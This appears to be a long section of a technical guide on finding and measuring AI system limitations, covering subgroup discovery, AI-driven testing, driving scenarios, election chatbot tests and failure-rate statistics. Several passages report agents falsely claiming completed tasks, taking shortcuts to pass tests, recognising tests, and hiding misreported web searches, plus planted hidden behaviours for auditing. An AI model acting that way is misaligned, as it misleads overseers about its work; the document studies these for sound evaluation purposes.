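Software can search for subgroups that nobody has labelled. It turns each case into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that similar cases lie close together. It then clusters the cases and picks out clusters with many errors. A person or a language model describes what the cases in a bad cluster have in common. The provider then checks on new data whether the system does worse on cases that fit the description.

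Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version of the clustering on their pneumothorax images. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. A radiologist comparing the two clusters would probably have noticed the difference. On limb X-rays, the same method failed to separate out degenerative joint disease, the model's weak point.

More recent methods find performance gaps that recorded attributes miss. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) used automatic discovery on a large chest X-ray dataset and repeatedly found subgroups with accuracy below 60%, while most subgroups were around 90%. Splitting the same data by recorded attributes showed no such weak groups. On skin images, the method found a group of 738 cases on which the model was right only 5% of the time. The discovered groups mostly followed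 visual features, not patient demographics. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) also found only slight differences between known subgroups, in a model that detects enlarged hearts. A provider should still check age and sex, since the law may require it, but small demographic gaps are weak evidence that no large gap exists elsewhere.

Researchers can most easily measure how often automatic discovery finds the right group by planting the weakness themselves. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) trained a pneumothorax model to associate medical devices with the absence of the disease. They looked at the ten images that the software placed most firmly in its suspect group. Between 54% and 64% had the planted feature, depending on the data the software could use, compared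 with 47% of the model's errors overall. This gain is modest, but the software also picked out the words "tube" and "line" from the associated text, which would have pointed an investigator to the devices. When the researchers instead planted a rare type of image, the figure rose to between 62% and 91%, against a baseline of 30%. When they corrupted some of the labels, only half of the variants beat the baseline.

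People can also misinterpret a suspicious cluster. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that users shown the same group of images formed different ideas of what was wrong. Even when a description fitted most of the group, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images of that kind. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds that a high error rate can come from sloppy grouping and proposes checking whether errors become more common as cases fit the description more closely.

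### How many findings survive a second look

Many plausible findings fail when checked on new data. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) examined a language model's errors on a public test of reading long documents. Of 34 properties of the questions, 20 were associated with a difference in error rate of at least ten percentage points. The researchers shuffled the property labels at random to see what differences chance alone could produce. Only one property stood out from the shuffled results, and its difference shrank from 36 points to 5 on examples they had set aside, so they confirmed none of the 20.

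The researchers also measured how often their procedure errs. In simulations with no real pattern, it confirmed at least one false pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of audits, compared with about 1.5% for a standard statistical correction. It missed real patterns much more often. With only 115 to 160 test examples, it confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time, and its detection rate reached about 80% only when the difference was between 36 and 47 points. A small audit that confirms nothing can therefore miss serious limitations.

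Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, ran a similar check on *agents*, AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, their software might build a new task with a database and a different file format, to see whether the agent would again fail to save its report. They tested 119 proposed explanations of failures this way. For 48 explanations (40%), the failure recurred in none of the new tasks, and for only 20 (17%), it recurred in at least two-thirds of them. For the rest, it recurred less often or there were too few tests to judge. A provider that writes down the first convincing explanation of each failure will probably publish several limitations that are each specific to a single task.

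### Experts and AI models that try to cause failures

In expert and adversarial testing, people with relevant knowledge look for inputs that make the system fail, rather than relying on the cases already collected in a test set. They need access to the system and a brief on which uses and harms matter. They try varied inputs, investigate odd results, and record each failure so that others can reproduce it. The provider groups these examples into failure modes and can later build critical scenarios from them. Because testers deliberately seek failures, the share of their inputs that cause one is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will see a failure. Finding no failures doesn't show that the system has none, since the testers may have lacked the skill or time to find them.

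Other AI models can now do much of the work of finding failure modes. In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a fixed number of questions to ask the model under test, which it divided between new topics and variations on questions that had already caused errors. The software grouped the errors by both the question and a description of what went wrong, because grouping by question alone tends to produce topics, such as "chemistry", instead of failure modes. It also compared failures with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, to find where the weakness ends.

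AI testers produce many faulty tests. Huang and colleagues went through 1,451 rounds of building tasks for ProbeAgent. Automatic checks rejected 349 candidate tasks, and an AI reviewer rejected another 638 that had passed those checks. In 565 rounds, an agent could pass the test by taking a shortcut instead of doing the work. In 255, the test enforced a requirement that the instructions never mentioned, which would make a competent agent appear to fail.

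According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents often report finishing a task when they haven't, and the AI models that judge the results tend to accept these reports because they sound confident. On one set of everyday app tasks, such false reports made up 75.8% of the failures among agents that explicitly declare a task complete. When a task leaves a trace in a database or saved file, a provider can avoid this error by checking that instead of the agent's message.

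### Complaints, incidents and bought components

Complaints and incident reports can reveal failures that no tester anticipated. Before release, a provider can draw on trials, earlier versions and public records of similar products. The provider tries to reproduce each reported problem, looks for a shared cause, and checks whether its test data contains similar cases. NIST recommends collecting feedback from people a system may affect as well as from its users. The person harmed is often not the user, as when a city's AI system turns down an applicant.

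Many failures never lead to a complaint. For example, a patient with a missed pneumothorax may not know that software analyzed the X-ray. Providers also learn little from reports about how often failures occur unless they know how much people used the system. Ten complaints from a hospital that processed 1,000 scans are far more worrying than ten from one that processed 100,000. Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 cases in which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode, and found that manufacturers ranked differently by number of events than by events per mile. A later section covers the rules for reporting incidents after release.

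A system can also inherit limitations from components that the provider bought or downloaded. The provider lists these components, collects their suppliers' documentation, and checks which of the documented limitations apply under its own operating conditions. Suppose the company behind a city's aid system buys software that reads scanned forms, and the supplier warns that it reads handwriting poorly. The warning hardly matters if the city accepts only typed forms, but if it accepts handwritten ones, the company has to test how often a misread form changes a decision, because the supplier can't know that. NIST advises organisations to keep track of the pre-trained models they build on and to pass known limitations on to the next organisation in the chain. It also notes that missing documentation makes it harder to trace a failure to its cause.

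Suppliers don't always provide that documentation. MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet*, a guide from a US non-profit research organisation, warns that vendors keep their training and validation methods private unless a contract requires otherwise. It also describes how the UK government, from 2014, used voice recognition to detect cheating in visa applicants' English tests without knowing how high the tool's error rate was. Undertrained staff checked the flagged recordings, and the UK cancelled thousands of visas and wrongly deported people. Buyers should ask for error rates before signing a contract, while they can still choose another supplier.

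### Why a longer list can mean a better search

A provider that uses all these methods will usually have more limitations to report than one that uses none, even if its system is better. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) isolated the effect of searching by having five AI models audit the same benchmark, which had 24 known defects. The best single model found 54% of the defects, and the five together found 83%. The list for the Radiation Planning Assistant also grew with each study. The first study found 68 possible failures. The second, which covered more of the tool's work, found 290, and the language models then added 79.

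ProbeAgent's search found 52 groups of failures for the model Kimi K3, one of the longest lists among the 22 combinations of model and software that the researchers tested. But when they ran 15 of these combinations on the same tasks, Kimi K3 had the lowest failure rate, failing 4 of 18 trials. Eighteen trials are too few for a firm ranking, but a buyer who compared models by the length of their failure lists would have rejected what may be the best one.

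The number of failure modes a provider finds also depends on how finely it groups failures. ProbeAgent sorted the same 961 failures into 505 groups when it used a rule for keeping dissimilar errors apart, and into 23 groups without that rule.

A provider can help readers interpret its list of limitations by also describing how it searched for them. It should state which methods it used, how many cases it tested, who looked at the errors and for how long, which attributes it could use to split the results, and how it grouped failures. It should also give the number of suspected limitations it tested, the number it confirmed, and the smallest difference it could reliably detect with its data. A failure rate on a fixed set of tasks that other systems have also attempted gives readers a measure of quality that does not depend on the search.

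A provider can also estimate how much its search has left undiscovered. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) borrows a method from ecologists, who have to judge from a sample how many species they have not yet seen. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably more to find. Applied to failure modes, the *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next test reveals a new one is

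U ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of tests so far and f₁ is the number of failure modes that have appeared exactly once. Suppose provider A has run 2,000 tests and found 40 failure modes, 4 of them once. Its estimate is 4 / 2,000, or 0.2%. Provider B has run 200 tests and found 10, 6 of them once, which gives 6 / 200, or 3%. B's list is a quarter as long, but its next test is fifteen times as likely to turn up something new.

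The estimate assumes that the provider keeps drawing tests in the same way, so it doesn't suit a search that focuses on weaknesses as it finds them. It also counts trivial and fatal failures equally. For adversarial testing, a better check is to plant known flaws and count how many the testers find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours for this purpose in *AuditBench*, and found that an AI investigator's success varied greatly with how the models had been trained to have those behaviours. A detection rate from planted flaws should therefore be reported with a description of the flaws, since natural ones may be harder to find.

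The provider of an X-ray tool could report all this in a short paragraph. It might state that it split 5,000 test images by age, sex and scanner, that two radiologists reviewed all 300 missed cases, and that it used clustering to find 14 possible weak subgroups and confirmed 3 of them on new images. It might add that it had no labels for chest drains and would probably have missed any difference in performance smaller than 15 percentage points. A hospital comparing this with a competitor's shorter list could ask the competitor how many missed cases it had reviewed.

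## Choosing and running critical scenarios

A provider that knows some of its system's failure modes can build tests around them. It has to decide which situations to test, how to turn each into a test it can run, and what counts as a failure. Engineers of automated driving have the most developed method for this, partly because they needed an alternative to ordinary road testing. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, note that it would cost too much to drive enough ordinary kilometres to prove a highly automated car safe. Much of the engineers' method also applies to X-ray tools and language models, except where it relies on physics.

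### From a sentence to a test

Choosing scenarios starts from the system's operating conditions. Suppose a system drives by itself on motorways at up to 130 km/h, in daylight and rain but not in snow. Experts use this description and their knowledge of traffic to think of situations that could go wrong. The provider then makes each situation more precise, in a sequence that Menzel and colleagues divide into three levels.

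A *functional scenario* describes the situation in words. For example, a car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. A *logical scenario* replaces the words with parameters, such as lane width, curve radius and the position of each vehicle, and gives each one a range. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of the field, describes how the ranges come from the operating conditions. A logical scenario can also include conditions (the truck must be ahead of the car) and the probability of each value in real traffic. A *concrete scenario* fixes one value for every parameter, and only a concrete scenario can be run.

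The levels exist because safety experts discuss situations in words while a simulator needs numbers. They also let an auditor trace a general claim about "cars cutting in" to the speeds and distances that the provider tried. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car manufacturer that derived logical scenarios for its lane-keeping system from a UN regulation.

A concrete scenario becomes a test only when someone adds the expected behaviour, such as how close the car may come to the truck. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on faults in electronic systems, requires every test specification to state the expected behaviour and its acceptable variations. The specification must also give the system's configuration, the environmental conditions and the inputs over time.

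The number of possible tests grows very quickly. It depends on how many parameters a scenario has, how wide their ranges are and how finely the team divides them, as *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) explains. A scenario in which another car cuts in might have five parameters: the two speeds, the gap, the time the other car takes to change lanes, and the road's grip. With 20 values for each, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million concrete scenarios, which would take one computer about a year to run at ten seconds per simulation. Halving the step size would multiply the work by 32.

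### How close a test came to a crash

To choose among millions of tests, a provider needs a score that says more than "crash" or "no crash", since most runs end without one. The most used score is *time to collision*, which dates from 1972, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). When one vehicle follows another and both hold their speed, it is

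time to collision = gap / closing speed.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 40 metres behind a truck travelling at 22 metres per second. The gap closes at 8 metres per second, so the time to collision is 40 / 8 = 5 seconds. With a gap of 16 metres, it would be 2 seconds. If the truck is as fast as the car or faster, the gap does not close, and engineers set the time to collision to infinity.

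Two situations with the same time to collision can require different amounts of braking. A car closing at 20 metres per second on a vehicle 100 metres ahead also has 5 seconds. The constant braking it needs is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap, which is 400 / 200 = 2 metres per second squared. The car behind the truck needs 64 / 80 = 0.8. On ice, where a car may manage only about 1, only the car behind the truck can avoid a collision.

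Time to collision also works badly at intersections, as *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) points out. Two cars on crossing roads may miss each other by a fraction of a second. Because they are never in the same place at the same moment, the formula returns infinity, the same value as for an empty road. *Post-encroachment time*, the time between one car leaving the shared area and the other entering it, is a better measure there. If the first car leaves after 4.0 seconds and the second enters after 4.3, the value is 0.3 seconds, which most people would call a near miss.

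A single lowest value also doesn't show how long the danger lasted. One measure in Westhofen's review counts the time a car spends below a threshold, and another also accounts for how far below it the car goes. If two cars each spend one second below a 3-second threshold, one at 2.8 seconds and the other at 0.5, the first measure is the same for both, but the second is 0.2 for the car at 2.8 seconds and 2.5 for the car at 0.5.

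None of these figures measures how bad the collision would be. A collision two seconds away is usually much more severe on a motorway than in a car park, so some measures multiply in an estimate of severity. Westhofen and colleagues recommend computing several measures, because a provider that selects "critical" scenarios by time to collision alone will probably leave some out. A provider that reports results on its thousand most critical scenarios should therefore name the measure it used to rank them.

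### Searching the ranges

Once each run has a score, finding the worst case is an optimisation problem. *Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten und autonomen Fahrsystemen* (2019) treats the parameter ranges as a space with one dimension per parameter, where each point is a concrete scenario with its own score. The software simulates a sample of points from across the space, then fits a statistical model that predicts the score from the parameters, a step that *Vectorized Scenario Description and Motion Prediction for Scenario-Based Testing* (2023) also reports in current search methods. It runs new simulations where the model predicts poor scores, updates the model with the results, and repeats. This can take far fewer runs than trying every combination, but the search may focus on one bad region and miss another.

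The provider needs the worst case that a good driver could have handled, because the worst score overall often comes from a crash that nobody could avoid. For example, if another car cuts in three metres ahead while travelling 20 metres per second slower, the time to collision is only 0.15 seconds. This is why the UN regulation on lane keeping compares the system with a model of a competent human driver.

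Finding bad cases does not show how much of the space the team has examined. To cover the space without testing every combination, engineers group values that should behave alike, such as all speeds on a dry road, and test a few from each group. They also test at the edges of the ranges, where systems often fail. Finally, they choose combinations so that every pair of values occurs together at least once, which takes as few as 400 tests for the cut-in scenario instead of 3.2 million. These tests can miss a failure that needs three particular values at once.

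Menzel and colleagues objected in 2018 that such techniques generate tests systematically but can't establish what coverage would be meaningful. Part of this problem can't be solved, because a team can measure coverage only over the parameters it chose. A manufacturer could test 95% of the combinations of values in its ranges and still have no results for low sun if nobody had made the sun's angle a parameter.

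### Scenarios nobody has thought of

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise although nothing is broken, for example when a working camera and correct software mistake a white trailer for the sky. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour, which gives four classes: known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the explicit treatment of the unknown unsafe class as the standard's original contribution.

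Known unsafe scenarios are easier to test than unknown ones. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how engineers usually do it. They start from a possible weakness, write scenarios that would expose it, derive concrete tests, and set pass-fail criteria for the vehicle's behaviour. If the vehicle fails, the manufacturer can improve it or exclude the situation from its operating conditions.

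*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system, explains that testing can find some unknown unsafe scenarios, which then become known. Parameter search helps, but it finds only new combinations of familiar parameters. Discovering that a new parameter matters, such as the angle of the sun, usually takes real traffic or a tester who is free to choose what to vary.

Testing can also estimate how often the system would meet the unsafe scenarios that remain. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The data for this has to come from driving that was not selected for difficulty. Even a large set of critical scenarios can't supply the estimate, because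 it contains only scenarios that someone has already thought of.

According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the SOTIF standard gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the standard and still make claims that a buyer cannot compare. The standard also requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in the field, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes, which implies that testing before release won't find everything.

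### The method applied to X-rays and agents

The chest-drain problem was an unknown unsafe scenario until a radiologist read through the model's errors. The table applies the driving method to an X-ray tool and to a language-model agent that processes applications for financial aid from a city. All the scenarios are invented.

| Step | Motorway driving | X-ray triage tool | Agent for aid applications |
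|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario in words | A car cuts in ahead on a wet road | A patient without a drain has a small pneumothorax and is lying down | An applicant has an irregular income, and the income database stops responding |
| What varies | Speeds, gap, grip | Size of the air pocket, position, scanner, exposure, other diseases | Wording, language, number of documents, moment of the database failure |
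| One concrete test | One simulation | One image | One set of files and working tools, run several times |
| Failure | A preventable collision or too small a gap | No alert | A wrong decision, a forbidden action or a false report of success |
| Sign of a near miss | Low time to collision | A score barely above the alert threshold | No general measure |

A driving team can set a gap to 16 metres and run the test, but an X-ray team can't set the size of an air pocket so directly. It has to find a real image, alter one or generate one. Changing the contrast is easy, but making a convincing air pocket takes a radiologist's judgement. Someone also has to decide the right answer for each image, and experts may disagree about the smallest air pockets. The near-miss score is also less useful for X-rays. It can reveal cases that the tool barely caught, but a collapsed lung that the tool confidently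 misses gets a score like a healthy patient's.

According to *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA requires a precise statistical definition of the population the system is for, minimum performance levels that reflect the risk, and a test on independent samples from that population. Such a test gives good evidence about ordinary performance but includes few critical cases. If 1% of 2,000 emergency patients have a pneumothorax, the sample contains 20 cases, of which perhaps three or four are small and hard to see. The provider therefore needs a second test set with many more of these cases, and should keep its results separate from the average.

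The auditors' list of common pitfalls includes vague definitions of the population and *data leakage*, in which information from the test data gets into training. Critical cases are especially prone to leakage because developers naturally want to retrain a model on the images it missed. If they then test it on the same images, any improvement is very weak evidence that the model will do better on new ones.

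Agents are even harder to test. The wording of a request has no range or step size, and two requests with the same meaning can lead to different results. The method in ISO 26262 involves writing out all the inputs in advance, but a tester can't do this for an agent because its own actions determine what it sees next. The tester has to build a working environment with files and tools that respond. Since the agent may act differently on a second run, passing a test once is weak evidence that it will pass again.

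MLCommons uses a grid instead of parameter ranges. It crosses five groups of rules that a system should obey, on functionality, data protection, product safety, frontier safety (such as help with weapons or cyberattacks) and psychosocial limits, with two kinds of circumstances, ordinary instructions and attacks. This makes ten cells, and a tester can see which ones are empty. Ordinary requests can also violate privacy or safety rules, though they are easy to neglect when testing those rules. For example, a clerk who asks the aid agent to settle a case quickly might prompt it to open a medical file that it should not read. The grid can't show how much of a cell a test covers, so it serves as a checklist and can't replace a coverage figure.

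### Conditions that ordinary tests leave out

*Stress tests* push a system towards its limits. *Statement 28*, the Australian standard for government AI, requires agencies to measure response times and resource use under various loads. Response time matters because an X-ray alert that arrives after the radiologist has read the film is useless, even if the tool classified the image correctly.

Tests of *component failure* switch off or corrupt something the system depends on. A tester might disconnect the income database halfway through an application and check whether the agent stops and tells the clerk. How the agent responds to the failure matters more here than its final decision, because an agent that guesses the missing income will sometimes reach the right decision, and a test that checks only decisions would pass it.

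*Shifted data* comes from a hospital, scanner or year that was absent from development. Changing one feature at a time helps find the cause of a drop in performance, while testing the whole system at a new site shows what a new customer would experience. A provider that tests only at new sites may know that its tool does worse there without knowing whether the scanner or the patients are responsible.

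*Long tasks* allow small errors to add up. Suppose an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. It will finish about 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. Real agents can repair mistakes, but an early mistake can also spoil everything after it, so the true figure could be well above or below this. Either way, ten-step tests give little warning of failures on longer tasks. Long tests are expensive, but testers can reduce the cost by saving the agent's state late in a task and introducing difficulties there.

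ISO 21448 also requires scenarios for *foreseeable misuse*, such as a driver who falls asleep because the car seems to drive itself. The equivalent for an X-ray tool might be a doctor using it on a child when it is meant only for adults. *If the AI-enabled system did not work as intended*, a discussion aid for project teams at the UK Ministry of Defence, lists cases in which the AI misinterprets what a person wants. It adds that a strategic decision based on false advice from a trusted system could have a far greater ethical impact than any single action by an autonomous weapon. Some tests need real users, because testing the software alone would not reveal how readily people act on such advice.

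### Testing what people actually use

A test result applies to the system version, safeguards, tools, interface and users in that test. If any of these differ in deployment, the result may not carry over. A dispute about chatbots before the November 2026 US midterm elections involved nearly all of these factors.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, by Gardner and the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, reports on a test of seven AI platforms by the firm Dewey Digital. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics, such as deadlines and polling days, were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions had such errors, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

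NPR covered the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which programmers use to connect their own software to the model. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is plausible. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes several measures specific to its own app, Claude.ai. The app adds standing instructions to every conversation and shows a banner that directs people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. Claude can also search the web when that function is on. A program that calls the model directly gets neither the banner nor the app's instructions, and may run without web search. A model without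 search relies on what it learned in training, so its answers are likely to be outdated. But the seven platforms' answers contained more than 1.5 million citations, which shows that many answers drew on the web. The nonprofit's October announcement does not break this figure down by platform.

If the web results were comparable, the missing safeguards explain little of the error rate. Readers cannot check the reply against the announcement, which gives no separate figures for the two interfaces. Publishing both sets of figures would have settled most of the argument.

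Both interfaces matter because people also reach models through other companies' products. A similar dispute arose in 2024, when experts rated as inaccurate half of the answers five AI models gave to voters' questions. The Las Vegas Sun reports that the testers used developer interfaces, and that Meta objected that its Llama 2 was a model for developers that the public wouldn't use for election questions. But public chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe were running on it. A company that builds a voter service on a model needs to know how the model performs without the safeguards of the provider's own app.

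The systems being tested were also changing. In mid-October 2026, The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Claude would start using official voting data, and Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. A figure for all of October could therefore mix results from before and after a fix. Providers and testers can avoid this by reporting the date and version with every result.

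Users also differ in language and intent. A provider that tests only in English has no results for many of its users, and answers can vary by language. On the same voting questions, 32% of the Spanish answers were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% of the English ones. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) also compares languages, and it separates ordinary voters' questions from adversarial ones.

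### Who picks the scenarios

Critics can object that a provider that chooses its own scenarios will choose ones it can pass. This can happen even in good faith, because a provider tests for the problems it has thought about, and it has usually also worked on fixing them.

The figures Anthropic published in April show how this can happen. On 600 election prompts, half of them harmful requests and half legitimate, two Claude models responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time. On a separate set of more than 600 questions about the midterms, they started a web search 92% and 95% of the time. These results are useful, but they measure whether Claude follows Anthropic's usage policy and whether it looks things up. The post gives no figure for how often Claude then told voters the right date. A reader who saw only the April figures would hardly have expected the October test to find one wrong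 answer in three, although that test may have involved later models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

Testers can publish their rule for selecting scenarios before running them. *Innovating for the Public Good* covered every candidate in 63 races that two well-known forecasters rated as close in July 2026, and used the exact wording of popular Google autocomplete searches. With a rule like this, the tester can't quietly drop a question after seeing the answers, and an auditor can repeat the selection. The provider of an X-ray tool could commit to using at least 50 test images for every failure mode above a set severity. A published rule can still leave out important scenarios. Popular searches represent typical voters well, but someone who moved to another state last month has a rarer question and may have more to lose from a wrong answer.

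Another option is to have outsiders set the scenarios, as regulators do for lane-keeping systems. Outsiders have no product to sell, but they may have other interests. The nonprofit's questions included attack lines against Democratic candidates in ten races, and its announcement mentions no similar questions about Republicans. This could skew its findings on political content, but is unlikely to affect those on voting deadlines. Outsiders also know less about where a system is weak. A provider that knows its training images mostly show treated patients can test the system on untreated ones, which an outsider may never think to do. It therefore makes sense to combine outside scenarios with the provider's own.

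Providers can still tune a system to any scenario they have seen, whoever wrote it. Keeping some scenarios secret addresses this, but it has drawbacks. Providers can't point out mistakes in tests they haven't seen, and the ProbeAgent study showed how common faulty tests are. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when the model runs on the provider's own servers, since every question passes through them.

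The scenario levels allow a compromise. A regulator or buyer can publish the logical scenario with its ranges, so that the provider knows what the system must handle, and draw the concrete values only on the day of the test. A hospital can similarly announce that it will test for small, untreated pneumothorax, then use images from its own archive that no supplier has seen. For an agent, the tester has to write new documents and requests each time, which costs more. Once the tester has finished using a set, it can publish the set so that the provider can contest faulty items and other buyers can see what the system was tested on.

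## Putting reliability into numbers

Running its critical scenarios gives a provider a list of passes and failures. To turn that list into a rate a hospital can use, the provider must account for chance and for differences between the cases it tested and those the hospital will see. An invented example based on the chest-drain problem shows how much these two factors matter.

### One test set, two very different rates

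Suppose a provider tests its tool on 1,000 X-rays, each from a different patient with a collapsed lung.

| Group | Images | Found | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 800 | 780 | 97.5% | 96% to 98% |
| Without a drain | 200 | 150 | 75% | 69% to 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 930 | 93% | 91% to 94% |

If the provider repeated the test many times with new patients, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate. The table uses Wilson's formula,

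(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same result here. But if the tool found every case, the simpler interval would have no width at all, as if the provider had proved the tool perfect. Neither formula allows for mislabelled images or for a hospital with different patients.

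To estimate the rate at a particular hospital, the provider multiplies each subgroup's rate r by that subgroup's share w of the hospital's cases and adds up the results:

expected rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

If 90% of a hospital's cases have no drain, the expected rate is 0.1 × 97.5% + 0.9 × 75% = 77%. At that rate, an emergency department that sees 20 collapsed lungs a year would expect to miss four or five, rather than the one or two expected from the 93% average.

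The interval also widens to about 72–83%, because the estimate now depends mostly on 200 images. Another thousand images of patients with drains would barely narrow it. The formula assumes that the tool does as well on the hospital's untreated patients as on those in the test. If the hospital's patients tend to have smaller air pockets, the provider has to split the subgroup further.

### Why a hard test doesn't give a field rate

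If the provider had tested only the 200 patients without drains, it would have reported a failure rate of 25%. On a ward where a fifth of the cases have no drain, the same tool would miss 7% of all cases. The provider can convert one figure into the other because it knows what share of the ward's cases have no drain. It can't do this for a collection of prompts that testers kept because a model failed on them, since nobody knows how often similar prompts occur in use.

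Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour with ordinary traffic at OpenAI. For the ordinary traffic, they had a new model write the next reply in random conversations with an earlier model. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour predicted it 54% of the time, hardly better than chance.

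Forecasts based on ordinary traffic were less accurate for the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst error was for cases where the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between their test environment and the live service.

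Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues had a model read the transcripts, it classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

### What zero failures proves

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

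p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 100 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates software controllers that learn by trial and error, calculates that about 45 runs without a failure show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, and that 95% confidence takes 59 runs.

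Showing that a system fails no more than 1 time in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests if none fail, about 47,000 if one fails, and about 63,000 if two fail. If the provider fixes the fault instead of running more tests, the earlier clean runs no longer count in full because they were done on a different version of the system.

The tests also have to be independent, and ten X-rays of the same patient are not. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per patient and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 30,000 images, ten per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The images then count as about 5,500 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 1 in 1,800.

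Failures in the field also come in clusters. In the Californian data on self-driving cars, Pan and colleagues found that the rate at which Waymo's cars left autonomous mode seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But the variance of the monthly counts was about twice what independent events would produce. Once they allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish the fall from no change.

A clean result, meaning a test with no observed failures, can be strong evidence about common failures but is almost worthless for rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely a clean result is at two failure rates, one half the other. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean tests favour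 the lower rate by less than a factor of two. Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such failures and look for other evidence.

Skilled testers can provide some evidence that a model is safe. In Kaur's illustration, a team gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If the team instead succeeded with 85% of safe models, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail with a safe one. A high success rate with unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a failure informative. Providers could estimate both rates by giving the team models with and without planted flaws.

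### Collecting more of the rare cases

Suppose 1% of collapsed lungs are of a rare type that the tool finds 60% of the time, and it finds the rest 95% of the time. A random sample of 1,000 cases contains about ten of the rare type, and if the tool finds six of them, the confidence interval runs from 31% to 83%. If the provider instead collects 300 rare cases and 700 ordinary ones, the interval for the rare type narrows to between 54% and 65%. The raw average for this test set is 84.5%, far below the rate expected in ordinary use, because rare cases are overrepresented. Weighting the two groups at 1% and 99% corrects the average to about 95%.

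The provider can apply the same correction case by case, weighting each result by p/q, the probability of that case in use divided by its probability in the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered version, and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

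They could calculate the weights because both versions of the model assign a probability to every answer. The altered version must also be able to give every answer the original can, since no weight can correct for an answer that never appears in the sample.

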